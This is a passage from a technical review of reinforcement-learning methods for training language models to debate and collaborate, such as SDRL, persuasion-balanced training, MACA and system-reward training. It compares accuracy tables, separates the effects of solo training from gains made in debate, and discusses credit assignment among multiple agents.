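Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the pair. Random pairing draws any two of the eight responses. Frequency-based pairing takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common. If five responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, random pairing produces two matching answers 39% of the time, while frequency-based pairing always selects 12 and 15. Matching pairs can still teach a model to confirm a sound answer instead of changing it. Frequency-based pairing can leave out the right answer when it is rare. If 20 is right in this example, the model always sees two wrong solutions and has to reject both, whereas random pairing would include the right one a quarter of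 the time.

Frequency-based pairing shuffles the order of the two answers in each pair. The most common answer is usually the most likely to be right, so if it always appeared in the same position, the model could learn to favour that position.

### Results against a solo-trained baseline

The baseline models were trained with DAPO alone. Liu and colleagues tested five copies of each model in one round of debate on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, a harder American school competition. The table gives the majority vote's average accuracy across the four benchmarks, in per cent, before and after discussion.

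| Model and training | Before debate | After debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, DAPO | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SDRL, random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SDRL, frequency pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, DAPO | 52.8 | 52.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, SDRL, random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, SDRL, frequency pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, DAPO | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
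| Qwen3 8B, SDRL, random pairs | 56.4 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, SDRL, frequency pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |

These figures make it possible to split SDRL's advantage over DAPO into its two parts. For Qwen3 8B with frequency-based pairing,

$$\underbrace{61.6 - 53.6}_{8.0} = \underbrace{(56.7 - 54.2)}_{2.5\ \text{from a better initial vote}} + \underbrace{(4.9 - (-0.6))}_{5.5\ \text{from a larger debate gain}}$$

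More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the discussion. For Qwen3 4B, the initial vote accounts for 1.4 of the 4.8 points and the debate gain for 3.4. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the initial vote accounts for 1.3 of the 2.2 points, so the smallest model improved more at answering alone than at debating.

SDRL adds practice in discussion to solo training, so it uses more computation per step. Each step can generate as many as 1,024 second answers, eight for each of 128 questions, on top of the 2,048 first answers, an increase of up to half. Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra computation explains the result by stopping Qwen3 4B's SDRL training after 125 steps instead of 200. By then, the model had trained on at most 384,000 responses, compared with about 410,000 for DAPO's full run. It still scored 55.8% after the debate, 2.9 points higher than DAPO.

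With three copies of Qwen3 4B instead of five, the initial vote was about equally accurate after DAPO (49.6%) and SDRL (49.8%). Debate raised accuracy to 50.5% with DAPO and 54.4% with SDRL, a gap too large for the difference in initial accuracy to explain.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the two AIME sets make up half of the average. Repeating each debate five times reduces the randomness in the model's answers but does not make the questions more representative. On MATH-500, by far the largest set, Qwen3 8B scored only 2.9 points higher after debate when trained with SDRL than with DAPO. The table also covers only one round of debate. SDRL stayed ahead in longer debates, but accuracy on the competition problems rose in the early rounds and then declined with both methods.

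Training used a detailed critique prompt and showed the model one peer's response. In the tests, each agent read several peers' responses, with only the simple instruction from earlier debate studies to use them as advice. The improvement persisted, so the model had not merely learned to respond to one familiar prompt. Better prompts did not replace the training. When Liu and colleagues asked the agents to verify one another's reasoning, debate lowered the DAPO-trained Qwen3 4B's average from 44.3% to 43.6% and raised the SDRL version's from 45.5% to 49.1%.

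Training on mathematics had a weaker effect on other tasks. On four sets of commonsense, medical and preference questions, debate lowered the DAPO model's average score by 1.2 points and raised the frequency-trained model's by 0.2, so the training mostly prevented a loss. When summarising news articles, both models produced summaries that moved further from the reference summaries with each round.

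### Whether the model became a better critic

Liu and colleagues designed SDRL to increase the critique advantage, which is how far an agent's own assessment moves it towards the right answer. They acknowledge that this is hard to measure directly, so they counted how often agents' answers changed for better or worse in the first round. For Qwen3 4B, averaged over the benchmarks, changes from wrong to right rose from 5.3% of all answers with DAPO to 9.4% with SDRL, while changes from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

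They label the difference between these two figures $\delta$, the symbol their theory uses for critique advantage, but the two quantities differ. The measured figure is the debate gain counted agent by agent. In the theory, that gain depends on critique advantage and also on how much weight an agent gives to its earlier belief and to its peers, so a larger gain could come from judging peers better or from giving them more weight.

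We can approximate the correction and retention rates by dividing the counts by the share of answers that start out wrong and right, respectively. The table estimates those shares from each model's solo accuracy, which comes from a separate test. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Correction, DAPO | Correction, SDRL | Retention, DAPO | Retention, SDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 34 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
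| AMC 2023 | 30 | 56 | 95 | 98 |
| AIME 2024 | 6 | 15 | 95 | 97 |
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 8 | 97 | 94 |

On the three competition sets, SDRL roughly doubled or tripled the correction rate. On MATH-500, it helped only with retention.

A language model judge also scored written critiques out of nine. The average rose from 3.17 to 3.74, with the largest improvement in how specific the critiques were. Correctness improved less, from 0.78 to 0.88 out of three, and hardly changed on AIME 2024 (0.46 to 0.47). Most critiques of the hardest problems were therefore still poor, even though the agents corrected more of their answers. The scoring also favours SDRL somewhat, because the judged task requires the same sequence of steps as SDRL's training prompt.

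These rates come from groups in which all five agents had the same training, so better messages from partners may explain part of the change. Liu and colleagues also tested mixed groups. A group of three SDRL-trained and two DAPO-trained copies of Qwen3 4B gained 2.9 points from debate, compared with 3.5 for five SDRL copies and 0.1 for five DAPO copies. The benefit apparently doesn't require every partner to have the same training. The published figures for mixed groups are for the group's vote, so they don't show which members improved.

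### Teaching a model when to change its mind

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models specifically to give up wrong answers and keep right ones when a partner disagrees. They call the method persuasion-balanced training (PBT).

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, first discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program collected several possible replies by giving the speaker different instructions, such as to argue logically, appeal to emotion, accept the other's view or resist it. Each reply led to a different continuation, so the discussion grew into a tree. The score of a reply $y$ was

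$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'\,\in\,\text{replies to } y} s(y')$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that defends a right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3. If the speaker instead gives in and only one later reply is right, the score is 1, so the first reply becomes the preferred one in a training pair. The researchers kept pairs whose answers differed and balanced the cases of resisting and accepting. They then fine-tuned the models on the preferred replies and applied DPO.

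The test used new conversations with fixed text. In half of them, the model's side had given the right answer and the partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's side had given a wrong answer and the partner argued for the right one. The score for each half is the percentage of conversations after which the model gave the right answer. The two scores measure nearly the same things as the retention and correction rates used for debates. All versions of a model read the same conversations, so better partners or better first answers could not affect the result.

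| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to resist | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PBT | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PBT | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

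Training only to resist made the models worse overall because they also rejected good corrections. Balanced training raised retention sharply without lowering correction in either Llama model. In Mistral 7B, it raised retention from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered correction from 65.6% to 59.2%.

Training hardly changed the 70B model's solo accuracy on trivia, which was 73.1% before and 73.2% afterward. When a user challenged its answers with "Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell to 40.1%, while the trained model scored 73.4%. This is the clearest case of training improving a discussion skill with almost no change in solo accuracy, and the model is larger than most in this literature. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not run the test on a model trained only to answer trivia questions, so their results don't show how solo training would have affected the same skill.

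The skill also carried over to real discussions with a partner that had no such training. When neither model was trained, the accuracy of a 70B and an 8B Llama as a pair depended heavily on which answered first, because the first to answer was also the first to read a challenge. When the strong model went first, the weak one often lowered its accuracy. With a PBT-trained 70B model, the pair's average accuracy on trivia rose from 71.7% to 74.2%, and most of the difference between the two orders disappeared. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions outside the training topic, the pair's accuracy with the strong model first rose from 73.2% to 78.5%. With the weak model first, it slipped from 78.5% to 77.7%, so PBT helped only in the order that had been worse.

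### Learning from debate and answering alone

Three studies suggest that training a model on debates also improves the answers it later gives alone, which would be unlikely if discussion and solo problem-solving were separate abilities. The studies differ in how much of their evidence concerns solo answers.

Subramaniam and colleagues made several copies of a model and trained some as generators, which give first answers, and others as critics, which revise them. The generators learned from their own first answers that matched the group's final majority. The critics learned from discussions in which they had corrected a wrong answer or kept one that matched the majority. The main results are for the whole group, which debates again at test time, so the scores reflect both debate and training. Before training, a single Phi-3 model scored 45.6% on MATH problems and a group of copies scored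 53.4%. The trained group scored 58.8%.

The solo effect appears in a secondary test, in which the researchers trained a single model on debate answers and then tested it without debate. The table compares its accuracy (%) with the original model's.

| Model | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 75.6 → 75.0 | 46.8 → 48.9 |
| Phi-3 4B | 88.3 → 92.2 | 81.2 → 83.6 | 45.6 → 50.2 |
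| Mistral 7B | 10.8 → 17.7 | 35.6 → 51.2 | 16.6 → 17.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.2 → 44.0 | 75.0 → 81.6 | 46.8 → 48.8 |

Solo accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by 4.2 points on average. The standard errors are often around 2 points, so many individual changes could be due to chance, but the overall direction is fairly clear. Training used only 500 questions and no answer key. When the researchers repeated the process, a single model peaked after one round of fine-tuning and then declined as its answers became more alike, while the group of separately trained copies raised Phi-3's debate score on MATH to 66.0% over five rounds.

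*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* aims to improve a model's solo answers. Three agents debate a question, and their agreed answer becomes the target for training one model with GRPO. A matching answer earns 2 points, and the right format and brevity earn up to half a point each. At test time, the trained model answers alone. Across six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, solo accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, and by 3.1 points on GSM8K itself. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions, it rose by an average of 3.2 points, although the smallest model lost 0.9. On GSM-Plus, every trained model working alone was more accurate than a debate among three agents before training.

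The largest of these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the 2,400 test questions may overlap with the training pool. GSM-Plus consists of altered versions of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and the training pool has 10,552 questions, exactly eight for each. Models trained on GSM8K instead gained an average of 5.1 points on GSM-Plus, which is probably a safer estimate.

It is also unclear how much the discussions themselves contributed. Three models scored an average of 4.4 points lower when trained only on the questions that the agents had needed to debate than when trained on all the questions. The full set was larger, so this does not show that debate was unhelpful. But many useful training examples came from questions on which the agents agreed immediately, without discussion.

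*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* tests both settings. In its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model answer, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then treats final responses that agree with the majority as better than those that do not, again without an answer key. DPO was often the best of the several training methods tested. These averages, in per cent, are calculated from the DPO results on MATH, GSM8K and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems.

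| Model | Alone, before | Alone, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 11.9 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3B | 36.4 | 50.2 | 41.7 | 62.2 |
| Phi 4B | 45.6 | 48.5 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 8B | 36.8 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 70.3 |

The method was meant to teach models to use debate, but it helped them at least as much when they worked alone. On average, accuracy rose by 13.9 points for a single model and by 12.8 points for the vote after debate.

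Much of that improvement may come from finishing answers within the length limit. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and many of the original models' answers stopped before reaching a conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 57.9% on GSM8K before MACA and 77.4% afterward, while *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* reports 81.7% for a Llama of the same size without further training but with longer responses allowed. The researchers report that improvements persist without the limit, but the large numbers in the table apply to short answers.

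The benefit depended on debate, however. DPO raised solo accuracy on MATH and GSM8K by an average of 5.7 points when the labels came from a majority vote on first answers, and by 13.3 points when they came from debates and the training prompts included the peers' reasoning. If the majority is wrong, either method trains the model to repeat its own mistake.

### How far the two abilities overlap

One of MACA's control experiments helps to separate practice in discussion from practice in answering. It trained models with DPO on GSM8K debates, with and without the peers' reasoning in the prompt. Averaged over three models, including that reasoning raised accuracy after discussion by 3.0 points. About half of the increase, 1.6 points, appeared in the agents' first answers, before they had read anything from a peer. The remaining 1.5 points came from a larger improvement between first answer and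 final answer, so practice in reading other solutions helped the models answer alone about as much as it helped them gain from debate.

SDRL shows a similar overlap. For Qwen3 8B, frequency-based pairing raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 52.7% to 56.3%, and the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts from 58.0% to 65.0%. One likely reason is that each revised answer in SDRL is also a full solution to a mathematics problem, so training the model to revise also gives it more practice in solving problems.

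The shortened SDRL run suggests that this extra practice explains the solo improvement better than the improvement in debate. After 125 steps, Qwen3 4B's initial vote scored 51.8%, a point below the fully trained DAPO model, so its advantage in solving problems alone had disappeared. Debate still raised its score by 4.0 points, compared with 0.1 for DAPO. The small difference in initial votes could be chance, but the difference in debate gains is less likely to be.

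Training a model to answer alone could plausibly also help it collaborate, because judging a partner's answer depends on knowledge of the subject. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when their 8B model, once trained with PBT, changed its answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to its partner's predicted whether it would switch in 96% of cases. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect. The training had taught the model to compare the two answers against what it already knew. Solo training that raised the probability such a model assigns to right answers could improve its decisions in a discussion, even if that training included no discussion.

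These results suggest that the skills of answering and collaborating overlap, but only partly. PBT greatly changed how the 70B model responded to disagreement without changing its solo accuracy, and DAPO produced strong solvers that gained almost nothing from reading one another's work.

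## Rewarding the group's answer or the model's own

SDRL gives a model practice in reading other answers, but it rewards the model only when its own answer is right. Under a system reward, the model instead receives the full reward when the group's final answer is right and nothing when it is wrong, regardless of what the model itself answered.

*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, October 2026) compared system reward with solo training for one model in the same groups. It also tested the untrained model in those groups, so its results can be used to test directly the strong form of the claim, that solo training hardly raises a group's accuracy after discussion.

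### One model with fixed partners

The model being trained was Qwen 3.6 27B. Its three partners, gpt-oss-120b, kimi-k3 and nemotron-3.5-lightning, were all larger and stayed frozen. The four models worked together under three protocols.

- In debate, the models follow the procedure of Du and colleagues.
- In LLM-Blender, every model writes an answer, a ranking model orders the answers, and a further model merges the best three into one.
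- In SLM-MUX, each model answers the question three times, and the program picks a final answer from these samples, favouring models that answer consistently.

Five of the eight tasks have answers that a program can match against a key. They cover graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), applying theorems (TheoremQA), chemistry (ChemBench), cultural knowledge (CulturalBench-Hard) and general exam questions in 20 languages (MMLU-ProX). The other three, which use graded scores, are writing faster code for graphics processors (KernelBench), designing drug molecules (SMDD-Bench) and ranking genes by their effects in laboratory screens (AssayBench).

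Feng and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen for each task and protocol. Each training step covered eight questions, with eight complete discussions of each. They used the score of the group's final answer as the reward for every message Qwen wrote in that discussion. Only Qwen's own words affected the update.

The solo baselines, trained with GRPO and DAPO, practised the same tasks without partners and earned rewards for their own answers. Two other baselines tried to improve collaboration without reinforcement learning. One left Qwen untrained and described the group's procedure in its prompt. The other fine-tuned Qwen to imitate the messages it had written in successful discussions.

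### Why the partners' own score drops out

A natural measure of a model's contribution is how much better the group does with it than without it. Write $R_j$ for the group's score in discussion $j$ of a question, $K$ for the number of discussions, and $b$ for the average score that the partners would achieve without the model. Its contribution in discussion $j$ is then $R_j - b$. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the question, which gives

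$$A_j = (R_j - b) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}(R_l - b)$$

$$\phantom{A_j} = R_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}R_l$$

The partners' score is subtracted from every reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the average reward. Suppose the partners alone would get a question right 60% of the time, and the full group gets it right in three of four discussions. The contributions are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, with an average of 0.15. Subtracting that average leaves 0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure. The raw rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give the same results after subtracting their own average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is the same in both cases because subtracting a constant from every reward does not change their spread.

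Rewarding Qwen for its contribution is therefore the same training method as rewarding it for the group's answer. This means nobody has to run the partners without Qwen, which would have doubled the number of discussions.

### What each reward delivered

The table gives the group's average score over the eight tasks, out of 100.

| Training of Qwen | Debate | LLM-Blender | SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
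| None | 57.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| None, with a prompt about the group | 59.5 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Imitation of successful discussions | 58.9 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| Solo GRPO | 60.3 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| Solo DAPO | 60.3 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| System reward | 61.4 | 62.0 | 64.6 |

In debate, system reward added 4.0 points and solo training added 2.9, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim. Both solo methods improved the debating group on all eight tasks, and on two tasks one of them improved it more than system reward did. On TheoremQA, the group scored 67.0 after solo GRPO and 65.5 after system reward, and on SMDD-Bench it scored 68.9 after solo DAPO and 66.4 after system reward.

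Solo training helped much less under the other protocols. In LLM-Blender, the better of the two solo methods added 1.6 points, while system reward added 4.8. In SLM-MUX, the gains were 1.8 and 5.4 points. The solo gain was about a third of the system-reward gain under both protocols, compared with almost three quarters in debate.

The advantage of system reward in debate is also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for the system-reward score runs from 59.6 to 63.2, which excludes the untrained group's 57.4 but includes the 60.3 that both solo methods scored. In LLM-Blender and SLM-MUX, the intervals for system reward start at 60.2 and 62.8, above every solo-trained score. Feng and colleagues give no intervals for the solo-trained models, but one of similar width around 60.3 would exclude 57.4. So solo training fairly clearly helped the debating group, but it is unclear whether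 system reward helped it more.

These intervals account for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between training runs. The tests used one response or discussion per question. Feng and colleagues also chose which version of each trained model to keep by testing candidates on only 16 questions at a time, so the choice probably depended partly on luck.

The prompt that told the untrained model how its group worked did surprisingly well. It raised the debate score by 2.1 points, more than half the gain from system reward, and matched the better solo method in LLM-Blender. Imitation was less reliable. It raised the debate score by 1.5 points but lowered the SLM-MUX score by 1.0, and it improved the group in only 14 of the 24 combinations of task and protocol. Park and colleagues had also found that imitating good discussions could do harm.

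### A group reward also improves solo answers

System reward raised Qwen's own score in 21 of the 24 combinations, even though the reward never depended directly on whether Qwen was right. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen's solo score rose from 68.7 to 88.9 after training in LLM-Blender. The next table compares the average solo gains with the group's gains. The untrained model's solo average was 48.4.

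| Training of Qwen | Score alone | Gain alone | Group's gain in debate | Group's gain in LLM-Blender | Group's gain in SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo GRPO | 52.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Solo DAPO | 52.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| System reward in debate | 54.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
| System reward in LLM-Blender | 54.7 | 6.3 | – | 4.8 | – |
| System reward in SLM-MUX | 52.3 | 3.9 | – | – | 5.4 |

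After training with system reward in debate, Qwen scored 1.8 points higher alone than after solo GRPO, and its group scored 1.1 points higher. With either method, the group gained roughly two thirds as much as Qwen did alone. Qwen's better solo answers could therefore account for the group's whole advantage, so the debate averages are no evidence that system reward taught Qwen to collaborate better.

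SLM-MUX gives the opposite result. System reward improved Qwen's solo score slightly less than GRPO did, but it improved the group's score almost five times as much. Qwen must have learned something that its solo score does not measure. It may have learned to answer more consistently when it is right than when it is wrong, which would help the program choose between models. It probably did not learn critique, because the models in SLM-MUX work in parallel.

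Surprisingly, rewarding the group's answer produced a better solver than rewarding the model's own. One likely reason is that the two kinds of training differed in more than the reward. The solo-trained models saw only the question, while in debate training Qwen also read solutions from three larger models and practised using them to write its own answers. It also wrote at least two responses in each discussion, so each training step probably gave it more text to learn from.

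A fairer control would train Qwen in the same debates but reward its own revised answer. SDRL uses that kind of reward, as does MADA-RL for its critics, but Feng and colleagues did not run this control. Their results therefore cannot separate the benefit of a system reward from the benefit of practising among strong partners.

For each question, Feng and colleagues also checked whether Qwen's solo answer and the group's answer were right. Dividing their counts by Qwen's solo accuracy gives the percentages of its right answers that the group kept and of its wrong answers that the group corrected. The table shows these percentages for debate on the five tasks with an answer key.

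| Task | Kept, untrained | Kept, system reward | Put right, untrained | Put right, system reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 49 | 61 |
| TheoremQA | 95 | 94 | 22 | 14 |
| ChemBench | 89 | 93 | 34 | 26 |
| CulturalBench-Hard | 93 | 97 | 40 | 20 |
| MMLU-ProX | 96 | 97 | 38 | 25 |

After training, the group kept more of Qwen's right answers on every task except TheoremQA, but corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones on every task except GPQA-Diamond. The questions Qwen still got wrong were probably harder for its partners too, so the drop in corrections doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen became worse at accepting help. These figures resemble the retention and correction rates, but they describe the whole group and take Qwen's solo answers from a separate test. Without the same counts for the solo-trained models, they cannot show whether system reward protected right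 answers better than solo training did.

The printed examples, all from LLM-Blender, also show better answers more clearly than better collaboration. One question was how many ways the letters of BANANA can be arranged "up to the symmetries of the word". Before training, the group treated the word as a bracelet that could be turned and flipped, and answered 6. After training, it treated the word as a line that could only be reversed, and halved the 60 distinct arrangements to get the expected answer, 30.

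In two chemistry examples, Qwen proposed a wrong option before training and the right one afterward. In one of them, all three partners had been right from the start, but the merging model had adopted Qwen's mistake. A better answer from Qwen was enough to fix that result, and Qwen did not need to judge its partners' work.

### When solo training made the group worse

The best evidence for a conflict between solo and group performance comes from MMLU-ProX under SLM-MUX. DAPO raised Qwen's own score from 75.8 to 82.0 but lowered the group's from 85.6 to 82.0. GRPO raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points and lowered the group's by the same amount. The group answered 18 fewer of the 500 test questions correctly after DAPO and 13 fewer after GRPO. These drops are too large to dismiss, though either could be partly due to chance.

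The conflict seems to depend on the protocol, because the same DAPO-trained model raised the group's MMLU-ProX score in debate from 81.8 to 83.2. Solo reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. If Qwen began to repeat the same wrong answer in all three samples, SLM-MUX would more often choose that answer over a partner's correct but less consistent one. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

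Feng and colleagues report much larger losses on MathArena APEX-Shortlist, a set of olympiad problems that none of the models had trained on. In LLM-Blender, the group with the GRPO-trained model scored 20 points below the untrained group, and the group with the DAPO-trained model scored 25 points below. System reward raised the score by 7.5 points. But the test has only 40 problems, so these differences amount to 8, 10 and 3 problems, and the paper reports no confidence intervals for them.

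A gain of three problems could easily be chance. Even if the group lost none, an equally lopsided result would occur a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. The losses are harder to explain by chance. If the GRPO-trained group lost eight problems and gained none, the probability would be below 1%. If it lost twelve and gained four, which gives the same net loss, the probability would be about 8%.

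Feng and colleagues suggest that solo training made Qwen focus on solving problems by itself, so it did worse on problems beyond its ability. But they do not report its solo scores on these problems, so it may have just become worse at solving them. The system-reward model also had the advantage of having trained in LLM-Blender, the protocol used for this test. On the 103 questions of BixBench, a computational biology benchmark, DAPO left the group's score unchanged, while system reward raised it by 4.8 points, or five questions.

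Changing the protocol removes that advantage. Feng and colleagues tested models trained on KernelBench and AssayBench under two protocols not used in training. System reward improved the group in all four combinations of benchmark and protocol, and gave the best result in three. On KernelBench, under a protocol called Heterogeneous Swarms, it raised the score by 6.3 points, while GRPO lowered it by 2.9 and DAPO by 5.2. KernelBench scores are imprecise, with intervals of about 7 points either way in the main experiment, so the pattern across the four combinations is more informative than any single result.

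System reward also worked with stronger partners. Feng and colleagues retrained Qwen in LLM-Blender with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. On KernelBench, the group scored 17.4 with the untrained model, 18.5 after GRPO, 22.3 after DAPO and 25.4 after system reward. On AssayBench, both solo methods lowered the score by less than 2 points, which is too little to measure reliably on that test.

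Solo training can therefore harm a group's performance, at least on unfamiliar problems or with some methods of combining answers, though none of these losses occurred in debate.

### Two smaller comparisons

*Compositional RL* trains one of the participants. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GRPO to train a moderator that reads a debate between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which are not trained themselves. After each round, the moderator either asks for another round or ends the debate and gives an answer. It earns rewards for stopping when one of the debaters is right, for continuing when neither is, and for giving the right answer when it stops.

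Hu and colleagues also trained a control model to answer alone, using the same starting model, the same algorithm and the same 1,000 or so training questions. The table compares percentage accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 22.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| Untrained, chain of thought | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
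| Solo GRPO control | 81.6 | 19.3 | 4.6 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate with untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Debate with trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

The trained moderator's system beat the solo control on every benchmark. But on MATH-500, the control scored 29 points below the same model untrained and prompted to reason step by step. The control started from a prompt for direct answers and apparently never learned to reason through competition problems. Without MATH-500, the trained moderator's average lead over the control falls from 9.9 points to 4.6.

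More importantly, the control always answers alone. The comparison keeps the starting model, algorithm and training questions the same, but changes the prompt, the amount of computation and whether two other models take part. On GSM8K, the moderated debate used about 3,500 tokens per question, while the untrained model's direct answer used about 150. To test whether solo training helps a model moderate, Hu and colleagues would have had to use the solo-trained model as the moderator.

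The comparison with the untrained moderator is more useful, because the debaters stay the same. On MMLU, the untrained moderator gave a wrong final answer on 77 questions for which a debater had proposed the right one, compared with 15 after training. Part of the reduction came from stopping earlier, because longer debates expose the moderator to more changes of mind and competing answers. Accuracy still rose by 5.6 points on MMLU and by 3.2 on StrategyQA, which was not in the training data. A model can therefore learn to use a debate better even when the debaters don't change.

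The MADA-RL paper tests solo training better because its solo-trained models take part in the debate. Pulici and colleagues held the starting model, the six roles and the two rounds fixed. Two of the solo-trained groups outperformed MADA-RL, but they had more training data and more trained parameters.

The LoRA versions of the solo-trained models reduce these differences but don't remove them. Each still used its original training set, and each had 148 million trainable parameters, compared with 18.5 million for each MADA-RL agent. Copies of one solo-trained model also filled all six roles, whereas MADA-RL used six separately trained agents. When Pulici and colleagues used copies of just one MADA-RL generator and one critic, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 41.3%, the same as the LoRA version of STILL-3. Neither this drop nor MADA-RL's original lead over that model was statistically significant.

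### Sharing credit for one result

A system reward shows whether the group succeeded, but not which message was responsible. Strong partners make this reward harder to learn from. Suppose a group is right 90% of the time when the trained model's answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A right answer then earns only 0.1 more than a wrong one on average. With four discussions where the model is right and four where it is wrong, the standard error of that difference is 0.25, so the wrong answers will often appear better by chance. A reward for the model's own answer would always be higher for the right answers.

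Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that giving every agent the system's reward moves training in the right direction on average, but that random variation in the other agents' outputs adds noise to each agent's updates. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output leaves the average direction unchanged, so it can help only by reducing noise. The partners' score in *Compositional RL* is such a baseline, but it makes no difference because GRPO already subtracts an average.

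They also show why rewarding only the agent whose answer the system selects is a poor alternative. If two agents are both right and a program selects the first agent's answer 80% of the time, the first agent receives an average reward of 0.8, even though the system would have done equally well without it. Such a reward encourages an agent to get its answer selected whether or not it improves the result.

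In these experiments, several copies of Llama 3.2 3B answered GSM8K problems and a program selected one answer. With three agents, a training signal based on each agent's contribution did no better than shared reward. With nine, the contribution signal produced the better-trained agent in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 agents trained with shared reward ended up more than 5 points worse than before training, compared with none trained with the contribution signal. The agents never read one another's answers, but the noise in shared reward should also grow with the number of learners in a debate.

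Giving agents credit for one another's mistakes during training causes problems beyond noise. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in a system that researches difficult questions on the web. A main agent assigns parts of the search to subagents, which return reports, and then writes the answer. One model plays all the roles. The agents divide the work rather than debate, but the shared reward works in the same way. It can reinforce a misleading report that the main agent ignores, as in the example from *MarsRL*, and penalise a useful report that the main agent overlooks.

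Their method, LEAD-RL, filters the shared signal. During training, a separate model that has the correct answer labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. If $A$ is the team's score relative to other attempts at the question, a subagent's share before scaling is

$$g(A) = \begin{cases}\max(A, 0) & \text{if its report was helpful}\\ A & \text{if it was neutral}\\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it was harmful}\end{cases}$$

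If two of four attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Shared credit gives +1 to a misleading report in a successful attempt and −1 to a useful report in a failed one. LEAD-RL gives both of these reports zero, but it still gives +1 to a useful report in a successful attempt and −1 to a misleading report in a failed one.

Wu and colleagues started with a model already trained on the task by supervised fine-tuning, then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. All figures are percentages.

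| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 |
| Main agent trained, subagents fixed | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 |
| All trained, shared credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| All trained, filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 |

Joint training with shared credit lowered the system's accuracy by 1.5 points. Shared credit doesn't explain all of this drop, because training only the main agent lowered accuracy by more. The reports are clearer evidence of a credit problem, since the share of helpful reports fell by 6 points with shared credit but barely changed when the subagents were kept fixed. Filtering the credit raised that share above its starting level and shortened the search.

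The accuracy differences are small, and Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for them. BrowseComp has about 1,300 questions, so each score has a margin of roughly 2.5 points either way. The labels also favour LEAD-RL somewhat, because it was trained with the same kind of judgement later used to count helpful reports. This bias does not affect the comparison between shared credit and the supervised model, because neither used the labels in training.

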